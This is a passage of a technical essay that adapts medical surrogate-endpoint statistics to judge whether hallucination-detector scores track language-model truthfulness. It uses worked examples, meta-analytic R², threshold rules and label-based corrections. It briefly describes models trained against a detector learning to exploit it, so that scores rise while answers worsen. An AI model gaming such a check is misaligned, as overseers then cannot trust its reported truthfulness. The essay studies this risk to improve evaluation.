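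Repeated sampling does not show which answer from the old version corresponds to which answer from the new one. Suppose the old version answers a prompt correctly 80% of the time and the new version 75%. Retraining might have turned 5% of the answers from true to false and corrected none, or turned 25% from true to false and corrected 20%. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) derives similar limits on the number of patients a drug harms. There is at least supposed to be a fact about what would have happened to a patient in the other arm, but when answers are sampled separately, there may be no fact about which answer the other version would have given in place of a particular one.

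The developer can settle this by convention, pairing answers drawn independently. Given the prompt, the old answer then carries no information about the new one. Causal necessity now requires the two versions to be equally truthful on average over pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal scores. This is close to Prentice's fourth condition with the prompts matched. It removes the problem of easy and hard questions, but it is still too strict for a fair detector that makes some errors.

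The announcement doesn't depend on the pairing. In the single-prompt example, the average effect is a loss of 5 points however the developer matches the answers. The pairing matters only for claims such as "retraining corrected a fifth of the answers".

A more practical difficulty is that refusals contain no claims to score or verify. Similarly, Gilbert and Hudgens can evaluate a marker only in people who are still free of disease when it is measured. If the developer compares only prompts that both versions answered, the comparison omits questions that the old version refused and the new version guesses at.

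### Conditions that exclude the paradox

The developer's announcement requires only that a better score can't go with a loss of truthfulness, which is a weaker requirement than Prentice's definition. Several groups have looked for conditions that guarantee it is met.

Chen, Geng and Jia constructed a numerical example to show how weak the obvious conditions are. It concerns an imaginary heart drug that acts only by correcting an irregular rhythm, and *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* gives the figures. A normal rhythm raises the chance of a good outcome from 0% to 98% for 30% of patients, but only from 98% to 99% for the other 70%. The drug makes a normal rhythm less common in the first group (from 98% to 79%) and more common in the second (from 2% to 99%).

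Overall, the drug increases normal rhythms by 62 points, and a normal rhythm improves outcomes by an average of 30 points, yet good outcomes fall by 5 points. If the patients did not differ in this unmeasured way, good outcomes would rise by 19 points, the product of the two effects. Chen, Geng and Jia derived conditions on the unmeasured factor that prevent this reversal, but researchers can't test those conditions because they haven't measured the factor.

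*Novel Criteria* uses only quantities that researchers can estimate. It keeps the assumption that the drug acts entirely through the marker, and asks how strongly the marker must affect the outcome. With Z now standing for treatment, the average effect of S on Y must exceed the smaller of these two sums:

- 2P(Y = 1, S = 1 | Z = 0) + P(Y = 0, S = 0 | Z = 0)
- P(S = 0 | Z = 1) + P(Y = 1, S = 1 | Z = 0)

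In the heart drug example, the sums are 0.62 and 0.37 and the marker's effect is 0.30, so the criterion correctly fails to exclude the paradox. The criterion is close to the best possible, because when it fails, some process that involves the paradox could have produced the same data.

This condition can't help with a detector, however. A detector doesn't make a claim true by accepting it, so the effect of S on Y is zero and never exceeds the threshold. Any condition that requires the intervention to act through the surrogate has the same problem.

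Wu, He and Geng (2011) instead worked with the distributions of the surrogate and the outcome. As *Novel Criteria* points out, this requires outcomes from both arms, which trials that rely on a surrogate usually lack. With language models, verified samples can supply them. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions of this general kind, which together exclude the paradox by any of the routes that VanderWeele described. For true or false claims, with higher scores meaning safer claims, they are:

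- **Better scores go with truth.** P(Y = 1 | S = s, Z) rises with s.
- **Scores improve at every threshold.** P(S > s | Z = 1) ≥ P(S > s | Z = 0) for every s.
- **No loss of reliability at equal scores.** P(Y = 1 | S = s, Z = 1) ≥ P(Y = 1 | S = s, Z = 0) for every s.

Suppose the new version's claims were only as reliable as the old version's claims with the same scores. Since the new version's scores are better at every threshold, and claims with better scores are more likely to be true, its share of true claims would be at least as high as the old version's. By the last condition, its claims are at least that reliable, so its actual share of true claims is also at least as high as the old version's.

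| Condition | Data a developer needs | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Better scores go with truth | Verified claims at different scores | Holds for both versions |
| Scores improve at every threshold | Scores only | Holds: 76.0% accepted, then 85.25% |
| No loss of reliability at equal scores | Verified claims from both versions | Fails: 94.7%, then 85.3% of unflagged claims are true |

Ordinary validation studies test the first condition, and the developer's announcement reports the second. Neither provides evidence for the third, which fails. Checking the second takes no extra effort, and a developer with a graded score should check the whole distribution, not just the average. In the earlier example with three levels of suspicion, the average improved but the share of claims at the worst level tripled.

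These conditions suit detectors better than Prentice's, because they allow the new version's claims to be more reliable than their scores suggest. The fair detector in the earlier example satisfies all three. The conditions also make testing easier, since the developer only has to rule out a loss of reliability, and a one-sided test needs fewer labels than an equivalence test.

Hsiao and colleagues emphasise that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a violation doesn't prove that truthfulness fell. If retraining had reduced the share of flagged claims that were true from 33.3% to 15.3% and left the share for unflagged claims at 94.7%, the last condition would have failed, but the overall share of true claims would still have risen by 3 percentage points.

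A more serious limitation is that the last condition must hold in the comparison being made. In medicine, researchers can check it only in an earlier study that measured the outcome, and must then assume that the relation still holds in the new one. *Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information* (2025) makes such assumptions and calls them "strong untestable assumptions". A developer can test the condition by verifying a small sample of outputs from the new version. That sample can also test a weaker condition used by Landesberg and Narayan, which requires the conversion from score to truth to be right only on average rather than at every score.

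### How far the relation would have to change

If nobody has verified any of the new version's claims, the developer can still ask how much the relation between score and truth would have to change to reverse the conclusion. Hsiao and colleagues' method for this starts with an earlier study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. For each arm, they estimate a curve showing the average outcome at each level of the surrogate. They then generate hundreds of altered versions of these curves, apply each version to the surrogate values in the new study, and calculate the resulting treatment effect.

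The resilience probability is the share of implied effects that are negative, so a low value is reassuring despite the name. The resilience bound is a low percentile of the implied effects, such as the 10th. The resilience set contains every amount of alteration for which this bound is at least zero.

Hsiao and colleagues tried the method on two HIV trials that each compared three-drug with two-drug treatment. They used the earlier trial, with 830 patients in the analysis, to estimate the relation between changes in CD4 count and in viral load. From the later one, with 352 patients, they used only CD4 counts. With moderate alterations, the resilience probability was 1.4% and the bound was positive, suggesting a low risk of the paradox. With much larger alterations, the bound became negative. The "true outcome" was viral load, itself a surrogate for illness, so we can infer little from the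 result about how the patients fared.

The calculation is simple for a detector that only flags or accepts. Suppose the developer knows the old version's reliability at each verdict and expects the new version's to differ from it by random amounts, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ points. The score implies a gain of 5.7 points. Flagged and accepted claims make up 14.75% and 85.25% of the new version's output. If the two deviations are independent and roughly normal, the uncertainty in the gain has a standard deviation of

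σ × √(0.8525² + 0.1475²) = 0.865σ

If σ is 2 points, the chance that truthfulness actually fell is about 1 in 2,000. It rises to 9% at 5 points and 26% at 10 points. The 10th percentile stays above zero until σ reaches about 5.1 points, so the resilience set runs from 0 to about 5.1. The larger figures are rough because the reliability of unflagged claims can't rise much above 94.7%.

The calculation is only as good as the choice of σ. In the running example, reliability fell by 9.4 points among unflagged claims and 18.1 points among flagged ones, so a developer who had assumed a σ of 2 would have been almost certain of a gain that did not exist. Assuming an average deviation of zero is also optimistic if the developer trained the model against the detector. Hsiao and colleagues chose the amount of alteration themselves because a single earlier study isn't enough to estimate how much the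 relation varies. They suggest using several earlier studies to estimate it when these are available.

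## Predicting factual gains from a record of past changes

A developer who has verified many past changes can estimate, rather than assume, how much the relation between detector score and truthfulness varies. Each change has an effect on the score and an effect on truthfulness, and the developer checks how well the first predicts the second.

Suppose the developer has a record of five edits to a model's prompt and, for simplicity, knows both effects of each edit exactly.

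| Prompt edit | Fall in flagged share (points) | Gain in share of true claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 1 |
| D | 6 | 4 |
| E | 8 | 4 |

The best-fitting straight line is

gain = 0.6 × fall − 0.4

This line accounts for 80% of the variation in the gains (R² = 0.80). Medical statisticians call this figure trial-level R² when each pair comes from a clinical trial. For the 9.2-point fall in the developer's announcement, the line predicts a gain of 5.1 points, but in the running example the share of true claims fell by 5 points. The announcement was about retraining, and even if five prompt edits fit a line well, they are poor evidence about the effects of retraining.

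### The two-stage model

Daniels and Hughes (1997), in *Meta-Analysis for the Evaluation of Potential Surrogate Markers*, modelled pairs of effects from HIV trials. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, developed a closely related model with two stages. The first stage estimates both effects in each trial i. With Z equal to 1 for patients on the treatment and 0 for the others,

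surrogate = m_i + a_i Z + error

outcome = n_i + b_i Z + error

so a_i is the effect on the surrogate and b_i is the effect on the outcome. The second stage describes how these effects vary around their averages, a and b, from trial to trial. In the simplest version,

R² = cov(a_i, b_i)² / [var(a_i) × var(b_i)]

For a new trial that measures only the surrogate and finds an effect a_0, the predicted effect on the outcome is

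b + [cov(a_i, b_i) / var(a_i)] × (a_0 − a)

The true effect varies around this prediction with a variance of var(b_i) × (1 − R²). A fuller version also uses the surrogate's average level in the control group, which for a detector would be the share of the old model's claims that it flags.

Daniels and Hughes applied their model to 24 treatment comparisons from 15 HIV trials. The marker was the change in CD4 count over six months, and the outcome was AIDS or death within two years. On average, the rate of AIDS or death was about 8% lower for each 10-cell advantage in CD4 count. Given the usual random error, a new trial would have to show an advantage of 30 or 40 cells to make a benefit reasonably certain. Only 8 of the 24 comparisons showed an advantage of 30 or more. Many of the improvements were small, which may partly explain why CD4 counts so often improved in trials where patients did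 no better.

To check the model, Daniels and Hughes left out each comparison in turn and predicted its result from the others. All 24 results fell inside their 95% prediction intervals, but this is a fairly weak test because many of the intervals were wide. One ran from about a third of the standard treatment's rate of AIDS or death to more than two and a half times that rate.

Within single trials, CD4 count seemed to explain no more than about 30% of the effect of zidovudine. Daniels and Hughes point out that such a marker can still predict well across trials if it captures a similar share of every treatment's effect. The same applies to a detector whose errors distort every comparison in the same way. Because the line is fitted to past changes in the measured score and in true factuality, a constant distortion only shifts the line or changes its slope, whereas one that varies from change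 to change scatters the points and lowers R².

### High and low R² in cancer trials

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* compares two markers in breast cancer. The first is pathological complete response, meaning that no invasive tumour remains at surgery after drug treatment. Patients with a complete response do much better than those without one, but across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, the trial-level R² between treatments' effects on complete response and on later relapse or death was only 0.03. The second marker is disease-free survival in patients who took drugs against the HER2 protein after surgery. In 8 trials with 21,480 patients, its R² with overall survival was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.00).

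Complete response is like a detector with a high AUROC. It separates patients with good and bad prospects, but a treatment that produces more complete responses doesn't reliably prevent more relapses.

A high R² can also fail to generalize. Buyse and colleagues reported an R² of 0.94 for time to progression as a surrogate for survival in advanced ovarian cancer. They had only four trials, so they treated each hospital in the two largest as a separate unit, which gave 50 units of 2 to 274 patients each. All four trials compared the same two drug combinations, so the result shows that the treatment effects on progression and survival rose and fell together across hospitals, but it is weak evidence about a different drug.

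Chance may have raised the figure too. Time to progression and survival were correlated at 0.94 among patients, so a small hospital whose treated patients happened to live longer would usually show a large effect on both. A version of the model that separates chance from real variation gave a similar R² of 0.95, but with a standard error of 0.098 instead of 0.017. A later meta-analysis, *Assessment of Progression-Free Survival as a Surrogate End Point of Overall Survival*, covered 17 first-line treatment trials and 11,029 patients. It found a high correlation among patients but a low one across trials.

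The record for kidney disease is much larger. *eGFR slope as a primary endpoint for clinical trials of CKD progression* (Odler and Fu, 2024) describes a meta-analysis of 66 trials that tested 17 interventions on 186,312 participants. The marker was how fast the kidneys lose their ability to filter blood. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* reports a trial-level R² of 0.97 for this marker, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.00. Agencies that decide which treatments a health system should pay for give this kind of evidence more weight than biological plausibility or a correlation among patients.

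### The surrogate threshold effect

A developer can't tell from R² whether a particular fall in flags is large enough to act on. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* summarises two objections from Gail and colleagues. The first is that there is no obvious value below 1 at which a surrogate becomes good enough. The second is that unless R² is exactly 1, some uncertainty about the outcome remains however many patients a new trial enrols, whereas a trial that measures the outcome itself can keep reducing that uncertainty by enrolling more. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care publishes cut-offs for R², but *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls them arbitrary.

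Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a more practical measure, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the outcome. To find it, a statistician draws 95% prediction limits around the fitted line and looks for the point where the lower limit crosses zero. In the record of five prompt edits, the lower limit crosses zero at a fall of about 8 points, as large as the biggest fall in the record. An R² of 0.80 from so few changes is therefore little help in predicting the effects of ordinary edits.

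Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, calculated thresholds from two sets of ten trials. They measured each treatment's effect by a hazard ratio, the rate of events on the new treatment divided by the rate on the standard one. In the early-disease trials, which included 10,255 patients, the threshold for disease-free survival was 0.93, so a new treatment would need to cut the rate of recurrence or death by at least 7% to predict longer survival. Because a new trial only estimates this ratio, the ratio's whole confidence interval should lie below 0.93.

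For advanced disease (3,089 patients), the correlation between effects on progression-free and overall survival was 0.99 and the threshold was 0.86. Both figures depended heavily on one trial of 150 patients with an unusually large treatment benefit. Without that trial, the correlation dropped to 0.74 (an R² of about 0.55) and the threshold moved to 0.77, so a treatment would need to cut the rate of progression or death by 23% instead of 14%. The researchers found no fault in the trial and kept it. They concluded that a good record should include several treatments of differing effectiveness, so that the line doesn't depend on a single extreme result.

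### Why one well-studied comparison is not enough

Schultzberg applied these methods to changes in AI products, where the true outcome was an effect on users. For a hallucination detector, the true outcome is verified truthfulness.

Studying one comparison in great detail can't, in general, replace a long record of past changes, because Prentice's condition within each comparison and a high R² across comparisons are logically independent. Schultzberg proved this with two hypothetical classes of changes. In the first, the condition holds for every change, but a rise in the score goes with a worse outcome half the time. In the second, each change affects the score and the outcome equally, but random noise in the individual measurements makes the condition fail.

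A developer needs a set of past changes that resemble the next one. Schultzberg formalizes this by assuming that the past changes and the next one are all random draws from one population, and calls this the strongest assumption in the paper. Medical studies depend on similar assumptions. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) notes that these are untestable and that the literature often leaves them implicit.

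### Correcting for noise

Real records contain estimates, and random error in the estimates makes a relation look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's main example, the true R² is 0.6. The true effects on the score have a variance of 4 (in squared percentage points), and random error adds 1. The true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09, and random error doubles it to 0.18. If the errors in the two effects are unrelated, they don't change the covariance, whose square is 0.216. The apparent R² is therefore

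0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

A developer who saw 0.24 might abandon a useful score. The remedy is to subtract the known error variances before calculating R²:

0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.60

In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation, the uncorrected estimate of R² averaged 0.13 and the corrected estimate averaged 0.53, but a single corrected estimate was typically off by about 0.17.

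The correction can also make a score seem much better at predicting factual gains than it is. This can happen when a developer uses the same claims to calculate both the detector score and the verified share of true claims. If the sample from the new version is unusually accurate by chance, it will probably also get fewer flags, so the errors in the two estimated effects will be correlated. In Schultzberg's simulations with a true R² of 0.60, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the average estimate to 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 raised it to 0.98. The developer can avoid this by using different prompts for the two measurements. Daniels and Hughes instead estimated the correlation by resampling patients and included it in their model.

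Selective records can also bias the estimate. Many developers carefully evaluate only the versions that already scored well, so the recorded score effects cover a narrow range, and their spread can be smaller than the noise the correction subtracts. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this turns a true R² of 0.6 into an estimate of 1. A developer who knows the old screening rule can correct for the selection, but it is simpler to verify some of the rejected versions too.

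### When to ship, reject or test a change

In Schultzberg's method, a developer uses the corrected record to decide whether to ship or reject a new change on the score alone, or to run a proper test of the outcome. For truthfulness, that test would be careful verification of both versions.

In the main example, the average change improves the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05 points, and the score effect has a standard error of 1 point. If both effects follow normal distributions, a change with a measured score gain of x has a predicted outcome gain of

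0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

The true gain varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216 points. The chance of no gain is 10% when the prediction is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277 points, which happens when x is 2.94. Similarly, the chance of a gain is 10% when x is −3.02. The developer ships changes with x above 2.94, rejects those with x below −3.02, and tests the rest.

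This rule ships 14% of changes, rejects 6% and leaves 80% to test. Among the shipped changes, only about 5% fail to improve the outcome, because most of them are well above the threshold. The value of the rule depends heavily on R²:

| True R² | Shipping threshold | Shipped | Rejected | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 14% | 6% | 80% |
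| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

With an R² of 0.6, halving the score's standard error lowers the shipping threshold to 2.36 points, and doubling it raises the threshold to 5.18. But even an exact score would leave a standard deviation of 0.19 points in the predicted outcome, so scoring more answers soon stops being useful.

These results assume that the developer knows the averages and variances. When Schultzberg estimated them from simulated records and set the acceptable risk at 5%, the share of shipped changes that brought no gain averaged about 3%. But the share exceeded 5% for one in five records of 100 changes, 13% of records of 200 and 6% of records of 400, and in the worst case it was almost 17%.

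The assumption of a normal distribution is more troubling. Schultzberg simulated a record in which a fifth of the changes belonged to an unidentified group with a weaker relation between score and outcome. The estimated R² was about right, at 0.34, but 26% of shipped changes brought no gain, when the rule was supposed to limit that share to 10%.

Predictions from extreme scores are especially suspect because they extend the line far beyond the changes that anyone has verified. If the developer in the running example applied the rule above to a 9.2-point fall in flags, the developer would estimate the chance of no gain at below 1 in 20,000, even though 9.2 points is almost four standard deviations above the average measured effect in this record.

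### A trial run on headlines

Schultzberg tried the full procedure on public data from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of experiments in which a news site showed readers different headlines for the same article. After exclusions, 183 experiments remained, each with one headline change. GPT-4o-mini rated every headline five times from 0 to 100 for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The true outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

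The corrected R² was only 0.023, and noise was not the main reason, since both effects were measured fairly precisely. The shipping threshold at 10% risk was 134 points, more than the largest possible difference between two ratings, so no change qualified to ship under the rule and all 183 went to a test.

That was the right decision given such a weak relation, and it is reassuring that the procedure did not produce false confidence. But the result has little bearing on hallucination detectors, because the changes were to headlines, not to an AI system, and the outcome was clicks rather than truth. A clear headline may even attract fewer clicks than one that withholds the point.

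### Which changes belong in the same record

Suppose a developer has records of prompt edits and of new retrieval systems. On average, the prompt edits lower both the score and truthfulness by 3 points, and the retrieval systems raise both by 3 points. Within each class, both effects have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, so R² is zero. Pooling the two classes adds 9 to each variance and 9 to the covariance, and R² becomes

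9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

The pooled line only reflects that retrieval systems are better than prompt edits. The developer can't use it to tell which of two retrieval systems is more truthful. Schultzberg also simulated a more realistic mixture of a class with an R² of 0.72 and one with 0.02. The pooled R² was 0.27, which described neither class. Under a rule based on the pooled data and meant to keep the risk below 5%, about a tenth of the changes in the weaker class shipped, and 10.6% of those brought no gain.

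Comparisons between whole models are an extreme form of pooling. Large models may well get better detector scores and make fewer errors than small ones, which would produce a high R² across a leaderboard. That R² would be little help in judging whether a small change to one model had made it more truthful.

Cancer researchers face the same problem when new kinds of drugs appear. Buyse and colleagues warned that their colorectal results came from chemotherapy and might not hold for newer antibody drugs. *The Validity of Surrogate Endpoints in Sub Groups of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* examines whether a surrogate's validity depends on how the treatment works. However, splitting the data too finely by treatment leaves few trials in each class. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* uses one model for 101 trials in five treatment classes. The model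 lets the surrogate relationship differ between classes, but the estimate for a class with few trials can also draw on data from the others.

For hallucination detectors, at least three classes probably need separate records:

- **Prompt changes** leave the model's weights alone, so its knowledge stays the same. But they can easily change how it expresses that knowledge, and detectors often respond to style. In Crayton's experiment, the scorer measured a much larger effect from a confident prompt than the reference model did. An instruction to sound less certain and an instruction to check dates may need separate classes.
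- **Retrieval changes** give the model new evidence. With accurate documents, support scores and truthfulness should rise together. With inaccurate ones, source checkers would accept the copied mistakes, and repeated sampling could miss them too if every answer drew on the same passage.
- **Training against the detector** can raise the score while the answers get worse, as Pham and colleagues found. Even within this class, the relation may change with the amount of training, since a model may first learn to avoid errors and later learn to exploit the detector. A record of short runs would then be misleading about long ones.

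The developer should define the classes before calculating R², because otherwise they could easily find a grouping that makes the score look good. Schultzberg suggests testing whether the slope is the same in each proposed class and whether the fitted line correctly predicts changes left out of the record. A class can drift over time, so a developer who ships changes based on scores alone would still need to verify a random share of them.

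### A record for hallucination detectors

A limited search found no published dataset that records, for many changes, the effects on both a detector score and verified truthfulness. The training experiments contain only parts of such a dataset. Pham and colleagues provide a usable pair of effects for one model. Their training method lowered its error rate by 10.5 points according to an automated judge and by 8.4 points according to people. Amatya and colleagues had people check claims from six models, but only 50 claims from each, so the difference between any two models would have a standard error of about 9 points.

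A useful corpus could start with four classes: prompt changes, retrieval changes, training that doesn't use the detector, and training against the detector. Schultzberg's simulations suggest collecting about 200 changes in each. A hundred might be enough for a rough estimate of R², but a shipping rule based on so few would fail to meet its guarantee too often. The corpus should include successful, failed and harmful changes, and training runs of different lengths.

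The number of labels depends on how much the changes differ in their effects. Suppose about 80% of claims are true and the effects on truthfulness have a standard deviation of 4 points, or a variance of 16. If people verify 400 claims from each arm, one per answer, the error variance of a measured effect is

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 400 = 0.0008

or 8 squared percentage points. That is half the real variation, which the noise correction can handle fairly well. If the effects had a standard deviation of only 2 points, as they might for small prompt edits, the same precision relative to the real variation would require 1,600 claims per arm.

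Detector scores take little effort to produce, so the corpus could include scores for 10,000 claims per arm, taken from different prompts than the verified claims. Each comparison should also have its own sample of answers from the old version. If many comparisons shared one sample, an unlucky draw would shift all their effects in the same direction. People would also need to record refusals and the number of relevant true claims.

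Niwa and colleagues paid $7.50 per claim. At that price, 400 labels in each arm would cost $6,000 per change, or $1.2 million for a class of 200 changes. All four classes would cost $4.8 million, not counting the training runs. A group with less money could begin with one class and choose changes with large and varied effects, which need fewer labels.

Researchers could also use the corpus to test combinations of measures. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* extends the two-stage approach to an index estimated from several measurements. For language models, an index might combine the detector score with answer length, refusal rate and the share of copied words.

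Researchers should fit the relation only to prompt changes, retrieval changes and ordinary training, and then test whether it predicts the effects of training against the detector. If it did, a regression of the verified effects on the predicted ones would have an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1. The copying and padding experiments suggest that the relation would not carry over. In that case, a developer who used a detector as the reward could not rely on a record of other kinds of changes, and would need either a separate record for such training or labels on the new model's outputs.

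## Testing and auditing a detector with verified samples

Labels on a new model's outputs are much easier to get than outcomes in a drug trial, because a claim is true or false as soon as the model writes it, and a developer can pay people to check claims at any time. The developer can use a small random set of checked outputs, called a verified sample, to test whether the detector's score is still a good guide to truth for the new model, and to correct the score.

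### Converting a score into expected truth

Economists often want to estimate a policy's long-term effect before they can measure it. In *The Surrogate Index* (2025, first circulated in 2019), Athey, Chetty and colleagues do this by combining two datasets. One comes from an experiment and records who received a treatment, such as job training, and participants' short-term results, such as earnings. The other records short-term results and the long-term outcome, but not the treatment. They use the second dataset to estimate the average long-term outcome for people with given short-term results and backgrounds. They call this estimate a surrogate index and use the treatment's effect on it as an estimate of the treatment's long-term effect.

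"The Surrogate Index" tested its method on a job-training experiment in California. It set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and learned the index from three other sites. Data from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years fairly closely, with standard errors 35% smaller.

The method relies on three assumptions. Treatment must be as good as random among people with similar backgrounds, the short-term results must meet Prentice's criterion, and the relation between the short-term results and the outcome must be the same in both datasets. Athey and colleagues point out that the data cannot test the second assumption if the outcome is missing from the experiment.

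A developer can build the same kind of index for a detector. In the running example, 94.7% of the old version's accepted claims and 33.3% of its flagged claims are true. These two figures form a conversion, f(S), from the detector's verdict S to the expected share of true claims. The detector accepts 85.25% of the new version's claims and flags 14.75%, so the conversion predicts that

0.8525 × 94.7% + 0.1475 × 33.3% = 85.7%

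of the new version's claims are true. The actual figure is 75%. The economists had to assume that their conversion would carry over to the experiment, but the developer can check some of the new version's claims.

### Correcting the score with labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a few reliable labels with many automated predictions. The idea comes from survey sampling. Let D be 1 if the detector accepts a claim and 0 if it flags it, and let Y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The estimated share of true claims is

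average of D over N unchecked claims − average of (D − Y) over n checked claims

The first term is what the developer would report without any labels. The second term, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, estimates how much the detector's verdicts overstate the true value.

Suppose the detector scores 10,000 of the new version's claims and people verify another 400. On average, the 400 will include 50 false claims that the detector accepted and 9 true claims that it flagged. The rectifier is then (50 − 9)/400, or 10.25 points, and the estimate is 85.25 − 10.25, or 75%. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

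1.96 × √[variance of (D − Y)/n + variance of D/N]

which is 3.7 points here. The 400 labels alone would give a margin of 4.2 points, so this detector helps a little. A more accurate one would help more.

The method requires no assumptions about how the detector errs, but the checked and unchecked claims must come from the same population. If the developer used 400 labels from the old version, the rectifier would be about −4 points, because the detector is too strict on that version. The estimate for the new version would be about 89%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected score.

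Even with labels from the right version, an inaccurate detector can make the interval wider than the labels alone would. If 95% of claims were true and the detector had the old version's error rates, D − Y would vary more than Y. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) uses a variant of the method that gives the predictions less weight when they are poor. In large samples, the weight can always be chosen so that the interval is no wider than the one from labels alone.

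### The transport test

Landesberg and Narayan fit a conversion f on answers from a base system that have both detector scores S and trusted labels Y. For detectors with graded scores, f is a curve that never decreases as the score improves, and it can also account for properties such as answer length. For each new system, they apply f to its detector scores and use a small labelled sample from that system to test whether the average of Y − f(S) is zero.

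This is called a transport test because it checks whether the conversion carries over. The average of Y − f(S) is the true average minus the predicted average, which in the running example is 75 − 85.7, or −10.7 points. If it is zero, the prediction is right on average. That is a weaker requirement than Prentice's criterion, which applies to each score separately.

The sign of the gap matters because a positive gap means the old conversion underestimates the share of true claims. In the earlier example, the fair detector accepts 83% of the new version's claims, from which the old conversion predicts that 84.3% are true, when 90% actually are. The test would show a gap of +5.7 points, but the developer could still truthfully announce a gain.

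A correction based on sensitivity and specificity would handle that case exactly, because (0.83 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70 is 90%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction. Landesberg and Narayan compared it with their own method on 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers. Both produced reliable intervals, but theirs were about nine times narrower, partly because their method used the full range of scores instead of a yes or no. When they changed the proportion of positive labels in the calibration data from about 50% to 30% or 70%, their conversion was wrong by 14 points, while the other correction stayed within a point. So a developer who expects truthfulness to change a lot shouldn't rely on an old conversion without new labels, even if the detector's error rates are stable.

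With labels from the new system, the developer can correct the prediction as well as test it. The corrected estimator is

(1/n) Σ f(Sᵢ) + (1/m) Σ [Yᵢ − f⁻ⁱ(Sᵢ)]

The first sum covers all n scored answers and gives the predicted average. The second covers only the m labelled answers and gives the average error of the predictions. In the running example, the terms are 85.7% and about −10.7 points, which add up to 75%.

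The superscript in f⁻ⁱ means that the conversion used for answer i was fitted without that answer or others in its group. This matters when the same labels are used to fit f and to measure its errors, because a fitted curve tends to follow its own data too closely, which makes its errors look too small. To get a confidence interval, Landesberg and Narayan repeatedly resample the prompts, refit f each time, and measure how much the result varies.

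Adding the second term corrects only the average, so if a system fails the test, Landesberg and Narayan prefer to fit a new conversion on that system's own labels or to make no claim about its absolute level.

### An experiment with five systems

Landesberg and Narayan tested their method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Five systems answered every prompt:

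- Llama 3.3 70B, the base system
- the same model and instructions with a different random seed
- the same model with different instructions
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a system designed to give unhelpful, confusing answers

The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. OpenAI's GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, scored the quality of every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth. They then hid most of the GPT-5 scores and tried to recover each system's average GPT-5 score from the remaining ones and the judge's scores.

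A 95% interval calculated directly from the judge's scores never contained the true average in 50 repetitions. Such an interval accounts for chance variation in the scores but not for the judge's bias, so it can be very narrow and still miss the true average. Converting the scores with f but treating f as exact raised coverage to between 15% and 52%, depending on the amount of data. The corrected estimator with resampling reached about 95% coverage. These figures exclude the unhelpful system, for which the conversion was expected to fail.

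Calibration improved rankings less. The uncorrected judge already ordered about 91% of pairs of systems correctly, and the best version of the method raised this to 94%. Calibration mainly helps estimate how good a system is, which a developer needs to know to say how much truthfulness has changed.

The three ordinary alternatives to the base system passed the transport test. The unhelpful system failed, with an average gap of −0.31, meaning the conversion rated its answers 0.31 too high on the 0-to-1 scale. This is a useful check that the test works, but a gap this large is easy to find. If individual errors varied as much as in the running example, about ten labels would be enough to detect it with 80% power.

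In a second experiment, when GPT-4o mini judged computer programs it had written itself, the conversion overstated their quality by 0.065. The experiment measured true quality by running the programs on tests, so the result doesn't depend on another model's output.

### When a model supplies the truth

The main experiment shows that a small sample of GPT-5 scores can predict the average of all GPT-5 scores, but it does not show that those scores are right. The scores measured general quality, which is broader than factual truth. If GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 both treated the same false claim as true, Y − f(S) would not reveal the error.

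Shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when the models came from different companies. When used as judges, models overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones.

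In the running example, shared errors could hide the entire loss of truthfulness. Suppose the model that supplies the labels accepts 60% of the false claims that the detector accepts, and labels every other claim correctly. It would then wrongly label 240 of the old version's 10,000 claims as true, and 750 of the new version's. In total, it would label 82.4% of the old claims and 82.5% of the new ones as true, so truthfulness would seem not to have changed. A transport test with these labels would still show a gap, but the gap would be about 6 points instead of 10.7.

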